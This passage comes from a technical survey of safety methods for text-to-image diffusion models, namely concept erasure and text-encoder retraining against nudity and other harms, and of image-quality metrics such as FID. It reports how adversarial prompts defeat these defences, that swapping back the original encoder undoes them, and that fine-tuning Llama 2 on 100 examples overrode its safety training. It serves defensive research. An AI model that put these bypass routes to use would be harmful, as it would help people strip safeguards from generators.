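where θ* stands for the original weights, θ for the new ones, and P_θ*(c | x) for the probability that image x shows the concept c. Images that clearly show the concept become rarer, and η sets how much rarer. Applying Bayes' rule and rewriting the result in terms of predicted noise gives a target for the denoiser:

target = ε*(zₜ, ∅) − η · [ε*(zₜ, c) − ε*(zₜ, ∅)]

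This is the formula for classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed. A training step goes as follows:

1. The model in training starts from noise and partly denoises it with the concept's name as the prompt, which gives an unfinished picture zₜ.
2. A frozen copy of the original predicts the noise in zₜ twice, once with the name and once with the empty prompt.
3. The formula combines the two predictions into the target.
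4. Training moves the model's own prediction for the name towards that target.

The team ran 1,000 of these steps, with one picture in each.

If one number in the frozen model's prediction is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "nudity", the target with η = 1 is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. For the prompt "nudity" at a guidance scale of 7.5, the frozen model computes 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The edited model computes 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05, provided that its prediction for the empty prompt has not changed, so guidance pushes the image away from the prompt.

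ESD's effect depends on which layers it trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the model, so it mainly affects pictures whose prompts name the concept. ESD-u trains all the other layers, which contribute to a visual feature whether or not the prompt mentions it. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, ESD-u also removed parts of that style from pictures in other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those pictures nearly untouched.

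For nudity, the team chose ESD-u because many I2P prompts produce naked figures without mentioning nudity. It reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had retrained on filtered data for 150,000 GPU hours, produced 417 such images.

The broader edit also affected images unrelated to nudity. Gandikota and colleagues used three versions of the nudity-erased model to generate images of ten kinds of object, such as golf balls and churches, and checked whether a classifier still recognised the objects.

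| Strength η | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity, but the damage to images of golf balls and churches grows fivefold.

### UCE: solving for the new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new weights, without training, for the part of cross-attention that processes text. Two matrices in this part turn each vector c from the text encoder into a key, W_k c, and a value, W_v c. Cross-attention compares each region of the picture with the keys to determine how much weight each word gets, then combines the values in those proportions. If the matrices map "nudity" to the same key and value as an empty prompt, the denoiser receives no information from the word.

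For each matrix W, UCE solves a least-squares problem:

minimise Σ_E ‖W cᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

E is the list of concepts to erase and P the list to preserve. Each erased concept cᵢ gets a destination cᵢ*, for instance the empty prompt for nudity or "art" for an artist's name. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

W = ( Σ_E W_old cᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ ) · ( Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ )⁻¹

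The whole edit takes less than a minute.

In a toy version of the formula, the vectors have two numbers instead of 768, and the old matrix returns every vector unchanged. "Nudity" is (1, 0), its destination is (0, 1), and the one preserved concept, "statue", is (0.6, 0.8). The first bracket has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (1.48, 0.64), and the second has (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying the first by the inverse of the second gives a new W with the rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). The table also shows "swimmer", which is on neither list, and the smallest edit that would erase "nudity" if no concept were preserved.

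| Concept | Old output | "Nudity" erased, nothing preserved | "Nudity" erased, "statue" preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Statue | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Swimmer | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.45, 0.95) |

If no concepts are preserved, the statue and the swimmer become indistinguishable. Preserving the statue leaves it unchanged. Because the two vectors are similar, this also reduces the swimmer's unintended shift from 1.13 to 0.49, but does not eliminate it.

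### RECE: erasing what the edit missed

Another weakness of the toy edit is that it moves the concept to a different input vector without deleting it. The vector (−0.33, 1.33) now produces the output (1, 0), which "nudity" produced before the edit.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, searched for such vectors in real models. Their method, RECE, first applies UCE and then looks for the vector c′ that comes closest to reproducing the old outputs across all the edited matrices:

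minimise Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ_new c′ − Wᵢ_old c‖² + λ‖c′‖²

This problem also has an exact solution. A UCE-edited model given c′ instead of a prompt generated naked figures. RECE therefore erases c′ with the UCE formula, derives a new vector from the result and repeats the process. For nudity, it runs three rounds, which take about three seconds in total.

The penalty λ‖c′‖² protects other concepts by keeping c′ short. A shorter c′ contributes less to the sums in the formula, so it changes the matrix less. In the toy example, sending both (1, 0) and (−0.33, 1.33) to the destination would determine the matrix completely, and the statue would end up at (0, 1.4) again. Gong and colleagues observed a similar effect in Stable Diffusion v1.4, which drew unrelated concepts poorly without the penalty.

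On I2P, NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts for the base model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. Counting only breasts, genitals and buttocks, the totals were 304 for the base model, 75 after UCE and 18 after RECE. CLIPScore (times 100) on harmless COCO captions was 31.33 for the base model, 31.26 after UCE and 30.95 after RECE, so the more thorough erasure reduced prompt fidelity more, but the loss was still small.

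### MACE: up to 100 concepts

A concept's name is not the only part of the prompt that contains it. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so in a prompt about a puppy, even the vector that marks the end of the text holds enough to draw one. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, handled this leakage separately from the name itself, in three stages:

1. **Clean the surrounding words.** A formula like UCE's gives the words around "airplane" the keys and values they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead.
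2. **Suppress the name.** The base model draws eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation model marks where it appears. A LoRA then learns to reduce the attention between those regions and the concept's own tokens.
3. **Merge the LoRAs.** Another least-squares problem finds one matrix that treats each concept's words as that concept's own LoRA would.

The third stage matters most when the list of concepts is long. In a plain weighted average the weights must add up to 1, so with 100 concepts each LoRA would keep only about 1% of its strength. AlignGuard's merging rule addresses the same problem by copying individual neurons.

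MACE also concentrates its training on low noise levels, late in the generation process. In the early steps, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker is only a vague face that could still become anyone, and changing those steps would damage images of other people called Paul. Lu and colleagues report that earlier methods typically handled fewer than five concepts at a time and that MACE outperformed them on objects, celebrities, explicit content and artistic styles. This approach suits celebrities because a name identifies them precisely, whereas a word such as "humiliation" doesn't refer to one recognisable thing to remove.

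### How harmless concepts are damaged

All these edits change weights that many concepts share. In UCE, the output for any vector c changes by (W − W_old)c, whether or not c is on a list, as happened with the swimmer. ESD-u trains layers used in generating every image. The two research teams, which share members, ran the same test on Stable Diffusion, erasing ten object classes one at a time, generating 500 images per class and recording how often a classifier recognised the object. In this test, UCE had no list of concepts to preserve.

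| Model | Erased class recognised | Other nine classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| ESD-u | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| UCE | 2.6% | 79.8% |

UCE removed more of the targeted objects than ESD-u and did no measurable harm to the other classes. ESD-u damaged the other classes considerably, most of all when it erased the French horn, which lowered accuracy on them from 75.8% to 49.4%. ESD-u also failed to erase churches, tending to remove the crosses and leave the building.

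The ten classes include a fish, a petrol pump and a parachute, so the test hardly covers closely related concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tests these with prompts that combine objects and attributes. Erasing "red car" also affected red buses, yet a model with "car" erased could still draw a red car. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark of concepts that look like the erased one, are related to it in meaning, or are often paired with it, as pepper is with salt. Most of the tested techniques suppressed some of these concepts or drew them with visible defects.

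Erasing one concept can also damage images of others. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) erased each of 13 concepts in turn and used the other 12 as controls, with ten images for each. The controls suffered most under gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the concept, and STEREO, which aims to withstand adversarial prompts. Erasing Van Gogh degraded pictures of a church and pictures in Picasso's style. With only 120 control images per model, the study can detect large effects better than small ones.

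A longer list of preserved concepts would help, but no list can cover everything a generator should still be able to draw. The list of forbidden names is also incomplete. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), a model with "Van Gogh style" erased still produced images in that style when the prompt asked for a starry night.

### Longer lists

In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased some of a set of 1,000 artists from the model, preserved the rest, and tested it on ordinary COCO captions. LPIPS here measures how much an image differs from the one the base model generates with the same prompt and seed.

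| Artists erased | CLIPScore × 100 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 31.32 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 0.47 |

The images change from the first erasures onwards, but they keep matching their prompts until somewhere above 50 erased concepts. Between 100 and 500, both prompt fidelity and image quality collapse. UCE failed similarly when Liu and colleagues used it to erase all 723 concepts from CoProV2.

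Part of the explanation is that each matrix takes in vectors of 768 numbers, so it can generally meet only 768 independent requirements exactly, and this test imposed 1,000. With one artist erased, the other 999 requirements are consistent with the old matrix, and the compromise does almost no damage. With 500 erased, half of the requirements conflict with the old matrix, and COCO captions, which are on neither list, are processed with whatever matrix results.

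Every artist added to the erasure list leaves the preservation list, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the erasure list's length. The drop at 500 may come as much from preserving fewer artists as from erasing more. The limit of about 100 also does not transfer directly to safety. A list of 20 harms is shorter, but "violence" covers far more pictures than an artist's name does.

According to Lu and colleagues, training a model's weights to erase concepts one after another tends to make the model forget earlier training, and erasing them all at once makes the edits interfere with each other.

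### HOSE: editing only where harmless prompts are weak

UCE weighs erasure against preservation, so a strong enough demand for one will override the other. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, replaced this compromise with a restriction on the edit itself. They collected the embeddings of a sample of COCO captions as the columns of a matrix C and calculated the eigenvectors of C Cᵀ. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a direction that the captions use heavily. The method keeps only the directions whose eigenvalue is below a fraction ε of the largest one, puts them into a matrix U and forms the projection P = U Uᵀ. The new weights are

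W + ΔW · P

For a harmless prompt that lies in the heavily used directions, P c is close to zero, so the output hardly changes even when ΔW is large.

The fraction ε is 0.05 in the early layers, 0.06 in the middle and 0.2 in most of the later ones. A higher value permits a stronger edit. The team keeps ε low in the early layers because errors there pass through more of the network, and it uses the low value again in the last four layers.

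The main experiment erased nudity and violence together from Stable Diffusion v1.4. SPEED, another recent method in the comparison, also uses a projection.

| Model | Body parts detected on I2P | Breasts, genitals and buttocks alone | Harmful images | CLIPScore × 100, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 560 | 327 | 3.86% | 26.38 |
| ESD | 147 | 74 | 3.49% | 25.18 |
| UCE | 159 | 84 | 1.82% | 23.98 |
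| RECE | 98 | 50 | 1.49% | 24.85 |
| SPEED | 109 | 50 | 1.93% | 25.98 |
| HOSE | 116 | 65 | 2.14% | 26.12 |

HOSE preserved prompt fidelity best and had the best FID among the edited models. RECE and SPEED left fewer exposed body parts than HOSE, and UCE, RECE and SPEED all left fewer harmful images. Wei and colleagues report an 80% reduction in harmful content, which fits the count of exposed body parts, but the share of harmful images fell by only 45%.

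The utility test also favours HOSE somewhat, because the preserved directions and the test prompts come from separate parts of the same dataset, COCO. The test provides little evidence about prompts for swimmers or anatomy drawings, whose embeddings probably lie closer to the directions that the edit changes.

The differences in safety between the edited models also depend on NudeNet's detection threshold, the confidence above which it counts a detection. The team set it at 0.7. At 0.5, HOSE and the five methods it is compared with all have between 391 and 425 detections, and at 0.8 they have between 45 and 56, so RECE's clear lead over UCE at 0.7 disappears at both settings. The base model also has fewer detections of female breasts at 0.5 than at 0.7, which is impossible if the images are the same.

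Safety and utility still conflict under the restriction, and the value of ε sets the balance between them. Applying the strictest value to every layer left 178 body parts and a CLIPScore of 26.20, while applying the loosest left 54 and lowered CLIPScore to 25.25. The standard version lies between the two.

In a small test on five object classes, erasing a class reduced its detection rate by 56% to 97% and changed the rates of most other classes by less than 6%. Erasing "tench", a fish, also reduced the detection rates of churches and cassette players by 11% each, which Wei and colleagues suspect was due to shared textures or backgrounds. The method needs about three hours of preparation, after which each erasure takes five seconds. The team did not test it on longer lists of concepts and expects related concepts to affect each other.

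### Newer architectures

*Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) reports that formulas like UCE's erase concepts less effectively on Stable Diffusion XL than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though XL still has cross-attention. The paper's alternative sets 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights to zero as it erases a concept, which confines the concept to fewer dimensions.

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) points out that ESD and UCE cannot be applied directly to FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 3, because these models lack explicit cross-attention layers. Researchers have therefore had to edit other parts of the models. *GEM* (2026) adapts ESD to FLUX by training the matrices that produce queries and keys, and notes that the right settings are less established than for older models. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure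 via Double Projections* (2026) instead applies UCE and a related formula to FLUX's embedding layers. Both suppressed the chosen objects. After the related formula erased "cassette player", sample images of nine other classes show little change.

FLUX processes text and images in partly separate branches, and erasure methods for it can tune the text branch. Z-Image, the generator studied in *Z-Erase* (2026), processes both in a single stream. Changing how such a model processes a word therefore also changes the weights it uses to generate the image, which probably makes it harder to erase a concept without damaging harmless ones.

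## Retraining the text encoder to read unsafe prompts as safe ones

The denoiser receives a prompt only as embeddings. If the text encoder gives "a naked woman on a beach" almost the same embedding as "a woman in a coat on a beach", the denoiser will draw the woman in a coat, although its weights could still produce the nude. Several methods therefore leave the denoiser unchanged and retrain the encoder, so that unsafe prompts get harmless embeddings and harmless prompts keep their original ones.

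Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, argue that retraining the text encoder is less likely to damage other concepts than retraining the denoiser. They write that the weights behind a concept are scattered across the denoiser's layers, while the text encoder stores distinct attributes in more localised parts. Their method, DES, needs no images, only prompts, and takes 90 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

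A developer could include exceptions, such as the request for an anti-bullying poster, among the harmless prompts. But the training sets described below are cruder and sort prompts by category or automatic score.

### SafeText: away from the old embedding

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, train the encoder with two terms that pull in opposite directions. With T₀ for the original encoder, T for the one in training, p for a harmless prompt and u for an unsafe one, the goal is

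minimise E[d₁(T(p), T₀(p))] − λ · E[d₂(T(u), T₀(u))]

The first term holds harmless embeddings still, the second pushes unsafe ones away from their old place, and λ sets the balance. For harmless prompts, d₁ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. For unsafe prompts, d₂ is −|cos|, the negative of the absolute cosine similarity. With the standard setting of λ = 0.2, this gives

minimise E‖T(p) − T₀(p)‖ + 0.2 · E|cos(T(u), T₀(u))|

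The second term reaches its minimum of zero when the new embedding is perpendicular to the old one. Pushing the embedding until it pointed the opposite way worked less well.

The team chose two distance measures based on a small experiment with embeddings from the original encoder. They changed each embedding by the same amount, either rotating or lengthening it. With a change of size 20, rotation removed 99.3% of the nude body parts from pictures for unsafe prompts, while lengthening removed only 35.7%. Pictures for harmless prompts changed a lot in both cases. The loss therefore controls only the direction of unsafe embeddings, but both the direction and length of harmless ones.

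The loss does not specify what the model should draw instead. A vector of 768 numbers has 767 independent directions at right angles to it, and all of them satisfy the second term equally well. SafeText's second term resembles the pure penalty that ruined the generator in one of the SafeDiffusion-R1 experiments, but it cannot fall below zero, and the first term protects harmless prompts while it is applied.

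The training data came from Civitai, a website where users share images and prompts. Each prompt in the collection has an unsafe level from 0 to 32. Hu and colleagues took 30,000 harmless prompts from levels 0 and 1 and 30,000 unsafe ones from levels above 8, after a text classifier confirmed the labels. They define harm as sexual content and nudity only, so SafeText covers just one safety principle.

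### Removal rates and LPIPS

The team measures safety by the removal rate, the average share of exposed body parts that disappear when the trained model draws the same prompt from the same seed. If NudeNet finds four exposed parts in the original picture and one in the new one, the rate for that prompt is 75%. The rate is undefined when the original picture contains no nudity, and the team does not explain in the paper how it handled such prompts.

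To measure utility, the team generates pictures with the original and the trained model from the same harmless prompts and seeds, then compares each pair using LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), as in the UCE experiments. LPIPS passes both pictures through an image-recognition network, here AlexNet, and measures the distance between the network's internal features for each, so identical pictures score 0. The team also computes FID between the two models' sets of pictures, rather than between generated pictures and photographs.

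The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The ranges cover four sets of prompts written by people or by a captioning model, and three automated attacks.

| Method | What it changes | Nudity removed, ordinary unsafe prompts | Nudity removed, attacks | LPIPS, COCO | FID to original model, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | whole model | 64–78% | 55–79% | 0.640 | 60.2 |
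| Safe Latent Diffusion | guidance at runtime | 60–74% | 60–67% | 0.572 | 53.0 |
| ESD | denoiser | 80–87% | 68–85% | 0.502 | 47.2 |
| MACE | denoiser | 89–91% | 87–96% | 0.522 | 53.9 |
| SafeGen | denoiser | 89–98% | 95–99% | 0.581 | 54.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 89–97% | 93–99.7% | 0.512 | 48.6 |
| SafeText | text encoder | 98.7–99.4% | 98.4–100% | 0.218 | 28.4 |

SafeText removed more nudity than any other method in all seven tests and changed harmless pictures less than half as much. The removal rates are strong evidence, since only 1.6% of the nudity remained even under SneakyPrompt, an attack that queries each model and adapts its prompts to it.

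The utility comparison favours SafeText more than it may appear to. LPIPS measures how closely a model reproduces the original model's pictures, which is what SafeText trains for, but a different picture of three green bottles may be just as good. The retrained model in the first row is Stable Diffusion 2.1, which would draw different pictures from the same seed even if it were better in every way. The team also ran Safe Latent Diffusion and SafeGen at their strongest settings. The comparison omits UCE and RECE, which barely lowered CLIPScore on COCO captions when they erased nudity.

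The training settings considerably affected these numbers. The standard run used a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 32 prompts and five passes through the data. When Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the removal rate rose and then levelled off, but LPIPS kept rising. More passes had the same effect, so training beyond the plateau makes harmless pictures drift further from the originals without improving safety. Larger batches also raised the removal rate up to a plateau, while LPIPS fell and then rose again. The team does not expect a general pattern in how batch size affects LPIPS.

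Hu and colleagues also applied SafeText to five other generators. On SDXL, it removed 90% to 97% of the nudity for ordinary unsafe prompts and 91% to 96% under attack, with an LPIPS of 0.293 on COCO captions. It removed somewhat less nudity than on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and changed the COCO images somewhat more. SDXL has two text encoders, and the team does not describe how it trained them.

### Where an unsafe prompt ends up

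Other methods map unsafe prompts to a specific target. The oldest of them, *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023), uses written safe counterparts. It started from harmless COCO captions and had a language model write an unsafe version of each, in one of 20 categories such as violence, humiliation or drug use. CoProV2 was built in the opposite order, with a language model writing the unsafe caption first. Safe-CLIP's safe captions are therefore ordinary descriptions of photographs instead of forced positive rewrites. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 to write the unsafe versions, and 100 examples were enough to override its safety training.

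One of the losses then maximises

cos(T(u), T₀(s))

where s is the safe caption paired with u. Another pulls the unsafe caption towards the embedding of the matching safe photograph, and two more protect harmless captions and images. With the new encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4, the share of unsafe images fell from 26.2% to 3.6% on the team's own test captions, but only from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P. Many I2P prompts, written by users of image generators, look nothing like a COCO caption with something unsafe added. On I2P, Safe-CLIP also added almost nothing to Safe Latent Diffusion at medium strength, where the rate went from 17.7% to 17.5%.

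A fixed safe counterpart may lie far from the unsafe prompt, and moving an embedding a long way can disturb others. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of general ability in safety-trained encoders to these fixed targets. Its method instead redirects each unsafe concept to the safe alternative closest in meaning, to change the encoder as little as possible. Compared with earlier methods, it recovered up to 8% in zero-shot accuracy, which measures how well a model classifies images without task-specific training. This tests CLIP as a classifier and doesn't show how well a generator draws with the new encoder.

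DES follows the opposite principle. Ahn and Jung assume that a more distant destination makes the model harder to attack, so for each unsafe prompt they pick the safe prompt s* with the lowest cosine similarity to it. Even these distant prompts turned out to have a positive similarity to "nudity", so the method subtracts that direction:

t = s* − α · n / ‖n‖

where n is the original embedding of "nudity" and α sets how much to subtract. In two dimensions, let n be (1, 0) and the chosen safe embedding (0.30, 0.95), which has a similarity of 0.30 to "nudity". With α = 0.5, the target becomes (−0.20, 0.95), and its similarity to "nudity" is about −0.21. Subtracting too much would move the target into a region that the denoiser has never encountered in training.

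Training pulls the unsafe prompt towards t. A separate loss term moves the word "nudity" to the embedding of the empty prompt, to counter attacks that extract the concept from the encoder and add it to a harmless prompt. The resulting pictures can have little to do with the request. For example, one adversarial prompt for sexual content produced a painting of a fox. Someone whose innocent prompt lands in the unsafe region also gets an irrelevant picture.

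AdvUnlearn defines its destination by what the denoiser does. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the method trains the encoder so that

ε(zₜ, T(u)) ≈ ε(zₜ, ∅)

AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder so that the denoiser's prediction for an unsafe prompt matches its prediction with no prompt. ESD uses a related loss to train the denoiser, but AdvUnlearn freezes the denoiser's weights and trains only the encoder. It also adds adversarial training, which repeatedly looks for altered inputs that bring the forbidden content back and trains the encoder against them. Hu and colleagues think AdvUnlearn changes harmless pictures so much because its loss was designed for the denoiser. That is plausible, but the adversarial training could also be the cause, and they did not test the two separately.

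*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested these four methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with the sexual prompts from I2P and four sets of adversarial prompts.

| Method | Destination of an unsafe prompt | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 67.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | a written safe counterpart | 38.1% |
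| SafeR-CLIP | the nearest safe neighbour | 35.1% |
| DES | a distant safe prompt, minus the "nudity" direction | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | the same prediction as for an empty prompt | 0.4% |

The two methods with distant or neutral destinations are far safer in this test, but the destination may not be the only reason. DES trained the whole encoder on 6,911 pairs of prompts about sexual content, the only harm tested, while Safe-CLIP trained a LoRA on 20 kinds of harm at once.

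DES can cover more than nudity. Ahn and Jung added 8,931 pairs on violence and illegal activity and neutralised the phrase "nudity, blood, politics" instead of "nudity". On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average unsafe rate across the six non-sexual I2P categories fell from 30.1% to 1.9%. The longer phrase is as imprecise as the word lists used in concept erasure, and including "politics" could affect pictures of a parliamentary debate.

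### The same place, but different neighbours

Most of these methods protect harmless prompts with some version of the following loss, taken over B harmless prompts:

L = 1 − (1/B) · Σ cos(T(pᵢ), T₀(pᵢ))

The loss is one minus the average cosine similarity between each prompt's new and old embeddings, so it is 0 if no embedding has changed direction. SafeText's Euclidean distance also compares each prompt's new embedding with its old one, but it counts changes in length as well as direction.

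Damage is possible even when the value is low. Suppose the embeddings have only two dimensions, so an angle describes each one's direction, and training turns every embedding by just 5 degrees.

| Prompt | Old angle | New angle | Similarity to "three green bottles", old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| three green bottles | 0° | −5° | – |
| three green glass bottles | 10° | 15° | 0.985 → 0.940 |
| two green bottles | −16° | −11° | 0.961 → 0.995 |

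Each prompt has a similarity of 0.996 to its old embedding, so the loss is 0.004. But the nearest neighbour of "three green bottles" has changed from another prompt for three bottles to a prompt for two. The denoiser is frozen, so it still responds to each direction as it did before. The new embedding for three bottles has moved almost a third of the way to the old embedding for two bottles, so the denoiser may draw the wrong number.

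The loss does not measure this because it never compares one prompt with another. Safe-CLIP is a partial exception, since one of its losses requires each harmless caption to match its own photograph better than the others in the batch. Averaging over prompts can also hide large individual changes. A loss of 0.02 could mean that all 100 prompt embeddings have turned by about 11 degrees, or that 98 have not moved and two are at right angles to their old positions.

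DES deliberately gives some harmless prompts less protection. Its utility loss has a second term, which adds the "nudity" direction to the new embedding before comparing it with the old one. According to Ahn and Jung, this weakens the constraint on harmless prompts that resemble "nudity", so their embeddings can move along with those of unsafe prompts. That probably helps against attacks, but the affected prompts are likely to include requests for swimmers, statues and anatomy drawings.

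In real encoders, Yousaf and colleagues found both changed neighbours and a general contraction of the embeddings. They call the combination semantic collapse.

### Swapping the encoder back

Anyone who holds the weights can undo these methods by putting the original encoder back. Poppi and colleagues installed Safe-CLIP in Stable Diffusion v1.4 by replacing the standard CLIP encoder. Reversing the swap is just as easy, since the original encoder is freely available and no training is needed. The denoiser, which these methods leave unchanged, can then generate everything it could before. In an openly released model, a safeguard that exists only in the encoder is therefore about as easy to remove as a runtime filter.

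A safety-trained denoiser is harder to replace if the developer has never released the original. This makes little difference for Stable Diffusion v1.4, because its original denoiser is public too.

The published attack success rates are for attackers who keep the safe encoder. With that encoder in place, DES resists attacks fairly well even when the attacker can use the model's weights to optimise them. The strongest such attack in the paper, UDA, succeeded 18.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. For image editing, where the user also supplies a picture that the text encoder never processes, Ahn and Jung report that on average 20.1% of results were unsafe with DES and 58.2% without it. About 16% of the supplied pictures already counted as unsafe.

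An encoder also cannot prevent harm that doesn't come from the prompt. This may be why the model Friedrich and colleagues trained on clean data still generated some unsafe images with the SafeCLIP encoder.

### Several encoders, or a language model

Many newer generators have more than one text encoder, and the developer has to retrain all of them, because any unchanged encoder may still pass unsafe content to the denoiser. FLUX.1, for example, combines a CLIP encoder with the much larger T5-XXL. Ahn and Jung trained each encoder separately with the same settings and tested the result with four sets of adversarial prompts.

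| Attack success rate | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With DES | FLUX.1 | With DES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 45.2% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 8.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73.9% | 0.4% | 36.4% | 6.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.1% | 0.9% | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| P4D | 94.9% | 0.7% | 63.2% | 9.6% |
| Average | 78.0% | 0.5% | 56.4% | 8.9% |

DES also clearly works on FLUX.1, where it did much better than EraseAnything, a concept-erasure method for the same model, which left a rate of 43.2%. (The paper's abstract gives DES's average on FLUX.1 as 9.47%, not 8.86%.) But DES's remaining rate is about 17 times higher on FLUX.1 than on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the original FLUX.1 was less vulnerable to these prompts. Training the encoders separately may be part of the reason, since neither can compensate for what the other lets through.

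The results also get worse on Stable Diffusion v2.1, a closer relative of v1.4. Yousaf and colleagues' SAGE extends DES with terms that preserve the arrangement of harmless embeddings. The average success rate of attacks against it was 1.2% on v1.4 and 12.2% on v2.1.

Retraining also loses much of its speed advantage with larger encoders. Two passes through the data took 90 seconds for the smaller CLIP encoder and about 11 minutes for a larger one. For T5-XXL they took more than five hours, because the model did not fit in the graphics card's memory. Ahn and Jung estimate that suitable hardware would make the T5-XXL training 1.5 to 8 times faster.

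Some recent generators, including FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, use a language model with billions of parameters as the encoder. Such an encoder might be better at recognising that a frightening scene is meant for an anti-bullying poster. But it would take more computing power to retrain, and where the original language model is publicly available, a user could swap it back in as easily as CLIP. It is unclear how well DES or SafeText would work with such an encoder, because the main results for DES only cover models up to FLUX.1, released in 2024, and those for SafeText only cover SDXL and other Stable Diffusion models.

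## Loss of image quality and diversity

Researchers usually measure the loss of image quality with one number, the FID. The AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 papers report values between 37 and 91 for unmodified versions of Stable Diffusion 1, so FID clearly depends on more than image quality. It is also a poor measure of diversity, which safety fine-tuning can reduce even when each image still looks fine.

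### What goes into FID

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced FID to evaluate generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator. FID takes its features from Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. The formula's mean term measures how far the average generated picture is from the average photograph, and its covariance term compares how widely the two sets are spread and in which directions.

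With one feature instead of 2,048, the formula shrinks to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the real (r) and generated (g) pictures. Suppose the photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Four models could then score as follows:

| Generated pictures | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal variety, but all slightly off in style | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
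| Right on average, with half the variety | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Right on average, but too scattered | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Only two kinds of picture, at −1 and +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three of these models have the same FID, although one has a style problem, one has lost variety and one produces too many odd pictures. The model that can produce only two kinds of picture gets a perfect score because its mean and standard deviation happen to match the reference.

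In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) produced a similar failure with actual images. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a set of 512 real ImageNet photographs. A safety-tuned generator is unlikely to produce such images by accident, so the ambiguity in the first three rows of the table matters more in practice.

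FID is also computed without the prompts, so it would not change if a model drew all the right pictures for the wrong captions. It mostly doesn't measure variety between seeds either, because tests on COCO usually draw one picture per caption. A model that drew the same picture of three green bottles for every seed could still score well if its pictures differed from caption to caption. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) points out that FID does detect a model that makes only one image per class, but detecting this requires drawing many images of each class.

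### Likeness to COCO

Many of COCO's photographs are cluttered, and a model can score worse for drawing tidier scenes. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 into the contributions of separate directions in feature space. A single direction, running from cluttered scenes to pictures of one clear subject, accounted for 24% of the total. The model's pictures lay further towards the single-subject end than COCO's.

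Lee and Kim then raised the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. This improved ImageReward but worsened FID, and about two thirds of the increase in FID came from that same direction. Few users would call a picture worse because it has one clear subject. Raising the guidance scale also improved ImageReward and worsened FID.

The FID result depends on the photographs used for comparison. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, measured the effect of the same increase in steps against six collections. FID improved with more steps on two collections of faces and worsened on COCO. They also computed precision, which reflects how realistic the generated pictures are, and recall, which reflects how much of the real photographs' variety the generated pictures cover. On COCO, recall explained 83% of the variation in FID and precision explained 68%.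 On FFHQ, a collection of faces, recall explained 67% and precision 99%. FID on COCO therefore seems to track coverage more than realism, though the evidence comes from eight settings of one model.

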